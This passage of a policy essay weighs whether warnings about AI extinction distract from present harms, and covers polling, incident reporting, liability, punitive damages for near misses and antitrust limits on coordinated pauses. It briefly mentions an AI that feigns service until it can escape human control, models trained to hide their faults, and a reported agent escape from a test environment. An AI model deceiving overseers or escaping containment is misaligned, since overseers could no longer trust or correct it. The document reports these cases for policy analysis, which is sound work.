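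A comparison with people who saw no headlines measures the effect of reading about extinction on top of one's usual news, not the effect of an editor replacing a story about bias with one about extinction, which is what many critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions also don't test the opposite complaint, that stories about present harms make people less concerned about catastrophe.

The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That goes too far, but the post is fair in pointing out that any bias Hoes had probably ran against the finding, since she announced the results by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". She was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to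 present problems.

A smaller experiment by Friedrich, a participant in a course on AI governance, found that students whom a survey had prompted to think about AI safety were more supportive of work on AI ethics, the field that deals with current social harms. Students who were more concerned about one also tended to be more concerned about the other, though this may only mean that some people worry more than others about everything. The project took four weeks and its subjects were students, so it adds only a little to Hoes and Gilardi's evidence.

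### Distraction among advocates and institutions

Alarm about one AI risk may distract advocates and officials even if it changes no voter's mind. Suppose a coalition of unions and safety groups gets half an hour with a minister. If its leaders use the time to discuss extinction, the minister may set up a testing institute and do nothing about wage theft, although the public cares as much about wage theft as it did before. Polls would not detect this, so a researcher would have to compare what coalitions ask for, whom officials meet and what gets funded.

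*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Some critics were always more concerned with power than with public opinion. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Surveys of readers cannot show whether talk of extinction gives those people more influence over the rules.

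In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance, and acknowledged being closer to the safety side, checked whether institutions had started paying less attention to present harms since the spring. President Biden's October executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. The Bletchley Park summit better fitted the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk.

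Funders still supported the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million for two years, compared with $1 million for three years in 2021. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million for three years, compared with $570,000 for five years in 2021. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and these might have been even larger without the warnings about extinction.

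Several critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's alarm, with sudden jumps for Narayanan, the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker. Reporters who cover a warning often call someone who disagrees with it, so alarm can make its critics better known.

The same person also analysed Google searches since January 2022, using a simple causal model. In the model, general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and other subjects, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in extinction may also directly affect searches about bias. If nothing else connects interest in extinction with searches about bias, holding general interest in AI constant isolates that direct effect. The analysis covered four AI issues, five well-known critics and five organisations. For ten of these 14 subjects, the effect could have been zero. More interest in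 extinction went with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fewer for copyright and AI ethics. All four effects were modest, at 0.4 standard deviations or less.

Other factors surely connect the searches. For example, a big copyright lawsuit could prompt Google searches in a month when few people were discussing extinction, and the model would count this as evidence that the two subjects compete. Its author accepted that the model was wrong about this and called the result weak evidence. The data on grants, followers and searches are evidence against a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but they cannot rule out a slow decline and are now three years old.

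The same person came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little reason to accuse one another of distraction. This is only partly right, because two people who both put the risk of extinction at 1% can still disagree about whether a campaign against it will keep a wage-theft bill from getting a hearing.

### What people say they worry about

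Opinion poll results differ greatly depending on whether people rate their worries or rank them. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. In various polls, about 60% were also concerned about losing control of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans found that 71% feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% feared people could use it to cause political chaos. Most people evidently have several of these worries at once.

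When the Seismic survey asked people to rank problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People may worry about every danger from AI without basing their vote on any of them.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages would move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message the top rating.

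Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Inequality and mental health did worse, though one unpopular message accounted for much of mental health's low score. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The result is stronger evidence against warnings of extinction than against warnings of catastrophe in general, since a weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help would also be a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies explains reactions to AI.

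The method also limits the conclusion because it scored the six themes relative to each other. One had to come last, even if all six would have persuaded many people. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked a threat to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The test took place almost a year before the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. That call may have changed how people respond to a warning about extinction.

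Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether hearing about extinction weakens a message about jobs, but their search data give a hint about whether alarm over a present harm affects interest in extinction. In August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. Alarm about a present harm may therefore have made people more curious about a future one, though search figures are volatile and a small rise in curiosity does not show that people will organize.

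Campaigners who talk about extinction report better results with politicians. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the advocacy group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. Others had advised the group to focus on "current issues" instead. A lawmaker in a briefing has far more time to consider an unfamiliar argument than someone choosing among four sentences on a screen. But ControlAI did not brief a comparable group about jobs, so we cannot tell which message would have persuaded more of them.

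### Persuasive messages and important problems

A message that suits its audience can work even if the problem it describes is less important than others. Importance depends on how likely a problem is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone can prevent it. But people judge a danger to be more common when they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A parent can picture a teenager confiding in a chatbot, but has no past example of humanity losing control of its machines to recall. The chatbot story is therefore easier to tell, and would be even if loss of control were a much greater danger.

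Experts have different worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three of 24 AI risks concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Neither jobs nor children appeared in the top five. But the experts were divided, and even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been if they had picked at random (12.5%). Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but only twentieth when specialists in each risk rated severity. The study suggests that this gap may partly reflect how salient the problem was.

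A campaigner can reasonably use a popular message to win support for a less popular cause. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this, and want campaigns about jobs and children to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit this may fail, because a legislature could respond to a teenager's death with an age limit on chatbots and consider the matter closed. People would be no less afraid of catastrophe, but the public pressure that might have led to broader rules would be gone.

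## Measures that serve several goals at once

After a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, a legislature could set an age limit for chatbots or require AI companies to report every serious incident to a regulator. The age limit would protect only children, while the reports could also alert the regulator to fraud, bad medical advice or a model that resists human control. So the measure lawmakers choose partly determines whether public anger about one harm helps address others.

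### Why one measure can serve several goals

Different harms may have the same cause. Some advocates of a broad coalition argue that most of AI's dangers come from a handful of companies whose decisions affect everyone and who answer to nobody. On this view, it hardly matters whether today's models are crude text predictors or the forerunners of superintelligence. A company in a hurry may skip both the test that would have caught a chatbot's bad advice and the one that would have caught its skill with pathogens, so slowing the company down would reduce both dangers.

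This argument works best when the harms come from the same company and the same product, but many present harms come from other companies and products. A landlord may buy biased tenant-screening software from a small vendor, and police were making wrongful arrests with face recognition before ChatGPT existed. Those tenants and suspects would be no better off if the leading laboratories stopped developing new models.

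Regulators with different goals also need some of the same information, but the overlap is limited. A consumer lawyer, a labour inspector and a safety researcher all want to know what an AI system can do, who uses it and how it has failed. But to show that a hiring program discriminates, an investigator needs the employer's records of who applied and who got the job. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need the model itself, preferably with its safeguards switched off. An antitrust authority needs contracts and prices. They can share mainly the means of getting information, such as skilled staff and a legal power to demand documents.

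A more ambitious argument is that present harms may add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The main example is a scenario called MISTER, short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. In it, by 2040 deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

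If Kasirzadeh is right, some work against deepfakes or mass unemployment also reduces the risk of catastrophe. But MISTER is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability. One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

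The argument also covers some present harms better than others. Deepfakes matter in the scenario because they hamper the response to a crisis, but wage theft does not obviously make a society less able to survive a blackout. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. The two kinds of risk also need different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons for decisive risk, and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data for accumulative risk, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

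### Arnold and Toner's list

In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) proposed six measures that people on both sides of the quarrel could support for their own reasons: public expertise, measurement science, independent audits, incident reporting, disclosure and clear liability. They admitted that these aren't a comprehensive agenda. The table adds two more measures and compares all eight with the four policy goals.

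| Measure | Goals it mainly serves | What it mostly leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | All four, depending on which agencies hire | Problems that no law lets the experts act on |
| Measurement science | Liability, catastrophic risk | Competition, labour |
| Independent audits | Liability, catastrophic risk | Competition, and labour unless auditors examine workplace tools |
| Incident reporting | Liability, catastrophic risk | Competition, lawful job losses |
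| Disclosure | Any of the four, depending on the information | Whatever the duty omits |
| Clear liability | Liability, and catastrophic risk in part | Competition, lawful job losses |
| Whistleblower protection | All four, if it covers every kind of wrongdoing | Dangers that no employee knows about |
| Reports on AI and jobs | Labour | Competition, liability and most catastrophic risk |

The measures on the list help competition policy least. Proof that a model is unsafe does not stop its maker from buying a rival, so advocates of competition would still need merger review.

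The other measures depend on public expertise, because an official who cannot judge a company's safety report has to take the company's word for it. Arnold and Toner wanted higher salaries, faster hiring and proper funding for the agencies involved. New York has made a start with its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to National Law Review, the act imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) and creates a state oversight office. But experts in such an office may be of little help to an inspector who wants to understand shift-scheduling software.

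Measurement science means developing reliable tests of what AI systems can do and how they fail. In 2024, published risk assessments relied heavily on red teams, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Arnold and Toner objected that red teams' results aren't reproducible and that marketing departments can pick whichever figures look best. Better tests would help a court decide whether a product was defective and a regulator decide whether it was safe to release. Developing them requires money more than legislation, and funders still have to choose which tests to improve, since a test for skill with pathogens cannot detect bias in hiring.

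Independent auditors would check both the products and how companies manage risk, instead of leaving companies to assess themselves. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies could require outside certification for at least some of the AI systems they buy. A public body could oversee the auditors, as one already does for firms that audit public companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. In September 2026, the state's governor signed a law that will require chatbot operators to assess risks before launch, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

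Incident reports let people learn from failures elsewhere. Aviation has a public reporting system with government investigators, whereas volunteers compile many of the records of AI incidents. Records of a series of small failures can support a lawsuit over harm already done and reveal a fault that would be much worse in a more powerful system. But lawmakers can write a reporting duty so narrowly that it serves only one goal. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone, but not a hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

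Disclosure duties make companies reveal information such as training data, test results and their procedures for managing risk. The effect of a duty depends on who can use the information. New York requires advertisers to disclose when they use a synthetic performer, which helps actors, and its disclosure law on algorithmic pricing helps shoppers. The RAISE Act's disclosures are more useful to safety researchers. Still, the Public Employees Federation, a New York union, listed the Act's risk assessments among its own successes (Walker, 2026), so at least one union values safety rules that do little for its members' pay.

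Whistleblower protection is useful because employees often learn of a danger before any regulator does. An engineer might know about a failed safety test, a discriminatory product or a secret deal between competitors. SB 53 protects only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. An employee who reports a harmful but lawful product may have no protection under either law.

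### New York's job-reporting bill

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would apply to publicly traded companies that do business in the state and to other businesses with more than 50 employees. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would have them estimate each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. They would also describe how people oversee their AI systems and how they protect sensitive personal data and reduce risk. The bill would yield some information about privacy and safety as well as jobs, though this would come mostly from companies that use AI and not from tests of dangerous models.

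In August, unions including the Teamsters asked New York Governor Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

An earlier attempt in New York may not be working. Since 2025, employers that give the state notice of a mass layoff have had to disclose whether AI was a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice in the year after the change cited AI. Over the first eleven months of 2026, employers across the United States blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts. Unless New York is very unusual, its employers are not disclosing layoffs related to AI. Connecticut and California have since passed similar notice laws, and California's takes effect in July 2027.

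The new bill would fine a company up to $500 a day for failing to report, or $182,500 a year at most. The state would have to reduce or waive the fine if the company corrected the failure within 90 days of a notice. Underreporting would be harder to detect than not reporting, because it is hard to say when AI has displaced someone. Suppose AI makes 100 support staff 20% more productive while demand for their work rises by 10%. The firm now needs 92 people, but without AI it would have needed 110. It has cut eight jobs and not created ten that it otherwise would have. The bill requires companies to report only displaced workers and positions that somebody used to fill, so the correct figure is eight. If demand had risen by 20%, the correct figure would have been zero.

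David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a related objection in National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related* (2026). He expects inconsistent data because the bill does not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more productive. The figures might still show large differences between industries, but they would be a poor measure of how many jobs the state has lost to AI.

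### How liability affects spending on safety

Most of the measures above help governments learn about AI, but liability can work even if officials don't know how to make an AI system safe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, describes this as liability's main advantage. Developers know more about their systems than officials do, so making them pay for harm gives them a reason to look for the best precautions themselves, such as waiting until better safety tools exist.

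Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage to outsiders, and a developer can make it less likely by spending on safety. The total cost in the table, in millions of dollars, is the safety spending plus the damages the developer can expect to pay.

| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Total cost if the developer pays for all the damage | Total cost if it can pay only $30 million |
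|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 6% | 7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4% | 6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.5 | 4.05 |

A developer that never has to pay for accidents saves money by spending nothing on safety. If the second million dollars of safety spending reduces expected damages by $2 million, and a third would reduce them by only $500,000, a developer that must pay for all damages will spend $2 million. Liability therefore gives developers no reason to make the risk as low as possible, which will disappoint people who want that.

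In the United States, an injured person often has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is hard, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his academic work, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current law does not count deciding not to build the system as one. Weil therefore wants strict liability. Courts could impose it under an existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, or state legislatures could pass new laws.

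The law also has to settle who pays for harm when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil told AXRP that most US states let a victim collect the full amount from any responsible company, which can then recover a share from the others. Hiring software raises the same question. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, but that employers remain responsible for the outcome. The European Union has a clearer rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, makes companies strictly liable when defective software injures someone.

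Lawsuits cannot deal with every harm. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of election misinformation, which is unlikely to create a legal claim for anyone. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and developers may move to countries with weaker rules. Companies will also do too little safety research, because their rivals can use the results without paying for them. Liability also does not help people who lose their jobs to AI, since an employer that replaces staff with software usually commits no legal wrong.

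### When damages exceed what a company can pay

The last column of the table shows the case where the developer has only $30 million. It cannot lose more than that, so it spends $1 million on safety instead of $2 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The last column would be the same if the accident did $100 billion of damage, because once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, a worse accident gives it no extra reason to be careful.

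Insurance raises the limit but does not remove it. Weil told AXRP that he understood the largest policies to cover around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. After a bad enough catastrophe, the courts might not be working, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Executives' fear of their own deaths gives them some reason for caution, but Weil points out that it is less than the deaths of eight billion people should give them.

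### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use them after smaller accidents to "pull forward" the liability that courts could never collect after a catastrophe. In a simple version, let U be the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, and let q be the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The punitive damages after such an accident are

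D = U / q

Before release, the developer then expects to pay q × D, which equals U.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is one death, or $10 million if a life is valued at that amount. The same fault has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident with $2 million of damage. With ordinary compensation, the developer expects to pay only $20,000 for the minor accident. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the expected payment would rise by $10 million, and the developer would have to take the possible catastrophe into account.

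This works only if dangerous systems tend to have small accidents first. If the chance of a minor accident were one in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, ten times Weil's figure for the largest insurance policies. Weil accepts that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning. His essay in Noema gives the example of an AI that understands its situation and might pretend to serve its users until it has a chance to escape human control.

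Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model to hide its faults. Weil therefore proposes high punitive damages only where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. A court would need to understand the system well to judge this.

Juries would also have to estimate U. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $81 billion, and extinction accounts for $80 billion of it. A jury that thought extinction a thousand times less likely would estimate about $1.1 billion. Weil replies that developers respond to the award they expect, so juries can make large errors as long as they are not biased in one direction,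 but nobody can check for bias in estimates of something that has never happened.

Current US law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and according to Weil's summary there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. The Constitution also limits their ratio to ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and the ratio in the example above is 500 to 1. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer would then have to convince an insurer to cover a model before releasing it, which would help if the developer's own managers did not believe in the danger.

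Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil's case is strong for injuries that courts can trace and companies can pay for, but van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better argument for a catastrophe that comes without warning, because only a rule that applies before release can prevent it.

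### Audits as evidence and as a defence

How lawmakers connect audits and liability largely determines whether each makes the other more useful. A victim who has to prove negligence benefits greatly from an audit report showing that the developer knew about a fault and ignored it. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness, so the report is less useful, but it can still help show what went wrong, and insurers can use it to set premiums. The EU directive links regulation and liability even more closely by having courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

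Liability can also discourage voluntary audits, since developers may not want to pay for a document that could help someone sue them. Requiring audits by law solves that problem.

The two measures become substitutes, or even conflict, when passing an audit protects a developer from lawsuits. Suppose the audit standard requires only the first $1 million of safety spending in the table. A developer that becomes immune by meeting the standard will spend no more than that, and the chance of an accident will be 6%. With liability alone, it would have spent $2 million and reduced the chance to 4%, so adding the audit has made the public less safe.

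Judges sometimes conclude that a regulatory scheme displaces lawsuits even when the legislature did not say so. Weil told AXRP that any new safety law should therefore contain a savings clause stating that people can still sue. A legislature can also reward good audits without granting immunity from lawsuits. Goldfarb suggested to Giella that employers should get credit for independent bias audits if they also fix what the auditors find. A court could treat the audits and fixes as evidence of reasonable care while still letting a victim show that the employer should have done more.

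### Whether shared measures are too weak

Critics can object that a measure everyone accepts is probably too weak to matter, and New York offers some evidence for this. A 2025 version of the job-reporting bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, told National Law Review that the tax was dropped because it wasn't clear enough where the money would go. The RAISE Act also lost much of its strength. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposed changes as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders only partly strengthened.

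But companies often fight even modest disclosure rules. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their answers might be wrong. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), the legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it. Hochul said she vetoed the bill because it also covered artistic work and might violate free-speech protections. The job-reporting bill has critics too. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told National Law Review that faulty figures could lead lawmakers to the wrong conclusions. A measure that suits advocates with different goals may still face serious opposition. Some shared measures are also much stronger than a warning label, such as strict liability,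 which could cost a developer far more.

Disclosure does little unless someone can act on it. Figures on displaced workers can help a union negotiate a contract, but they are much less useful to an employee without a union. The greater danger is that lawmakers pass a reporting duty and consider the problem solved. California went further in September 2026. It required employers to give notice of layoffs due to AI, and it banned them from relying on AI to decide whom to fire and from using biometric data to predict workers' emotions, according to ABC News. California's unions had lobbied for these laws, and states with weaker unions may stop at disclosure.

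Hinchey calls the New York bill a starting point, but it doesn't require the state to act on the figures. A stronger version could fund retraining once reported job losses in an industry reached a certain level. But if employers had to pay for the retraining, they would have another reason to report zero job losses.

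## Where the goals conflict

If a retraining charge leads employers to hide job losses, one policy meant to help workers undermines another. The case for pursuing several goals together can still hold if there are a few such conflicts, but a pattern of them would refute its second premise. Competition policy is the hardest test, because many proposals for making AI safer would slow companies down, give them reasons to cooperate or make it harder to start new ones.

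### More rivals, less caution

Competition authorities usually welcome a new rival, but people who fear a catastrophe may not, because a company that is afraid of losing a race has a reason to skip safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

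If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full caution if the formula gives more than 1. A little more caution makes a team's AI safer, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It also lowers the chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of caution, and losing to a rival costs the team e × s. The formula gives the point at which the gain and the loss are equal.

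The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% |

An antitrust authority that split four bitter rivals into eight firms would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. Halving the enmity among the eight would bring it back to 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. With four teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60% if each team knows its own skill, and to about 61% if each also knows the others'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer safety precautions, and stronger teams respond by doing the same.

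The model simplifies heavily by assuming that only one team can win, no customer prefers a safer product, and nobody sues. Recent events fit it only in part. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So competition had penalized caution but had not eliminated it. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic's chief executive had joined the call for a slowdown. Better tools may explain the speed as much as rivalry does.

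Reducing the number of rivals also carries a danger, because a single company with the only transformative AI would have enormous power over everyone else. The model leaves this out by treating a safe victory as equally good for the world whoever wins. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks for limits on the race, also acknowledges that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

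In the model, if a regulator required every team to choose a caution level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, whether there were four teams or eight. Competition authorities could then protect rivalry without weakening safety, if caution could be measured well enough to enforce the minimum. They could also promote competition in cloud computing or in products built on existing AI models, which need not add another team to the race. Designing policies this way would remove most of the conflict in theory, but will only reduce it as long as safety tests remain unreliable.

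### Whether laboratories may agree to slow down

Without a law that sets a minimum standard, laboratories would have to agree on one themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI companies, some for immediate use and some for when AI is more advanced. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but only if the companies show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the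 restrictions are indispensable and that substantial competition remains. Belfield later gave a talk on how companies could structure their cooperation to lower the legal risk. According to a summary by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, the talk presented competition law as both helping AI governance and being in tension with it.

American law may be stricter. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

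According to Felstead, the legal risk of the pause depends largely on how it is designed. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. The risk is greater if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another.

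The features that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Companies will not trust a pause without firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The companies also can't count on a court to accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the possible harm is a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and treble damages (three times the harm a plaintiff proves).

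In September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally coordinated to slow development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act even without an agreement to fix prices. In April, the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

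Lawyers disagree about how much useful safety work antitrust fears prevent. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. Antitrust concerns may explain why the companies left out unreleased ones. Companies can ask the authorities for advice beforehand, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months. Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over exemptions suggests.

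### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

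Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies sincerely fear a catastrophe, because the companies could still profit from a pause. Research and training take up much of a leading laboratory's computing budget, so a pause could save it a lot of money while its subscribers kept paying.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight and AI that dangerously improves itself. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith. The attorney general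 could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall security risk.

The bill has several weaknesses when judged by the other goals. A pause to give workers time to adjust to automation would not qualify, since unemployment is not on the list of risks. The bill explicitly bars companies from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices or divide up markets, but it does not repeat this ban for agreements to slow down. The exclusive-purpose requirement would probably rule out such abuses anyway. However, the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn what the companies had told it.

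Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Developers obeying a law would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The economic cost would remain, because customers would still wait longer for better products, but elected lawmakers would have decided that the delay was worth it. Felstead considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

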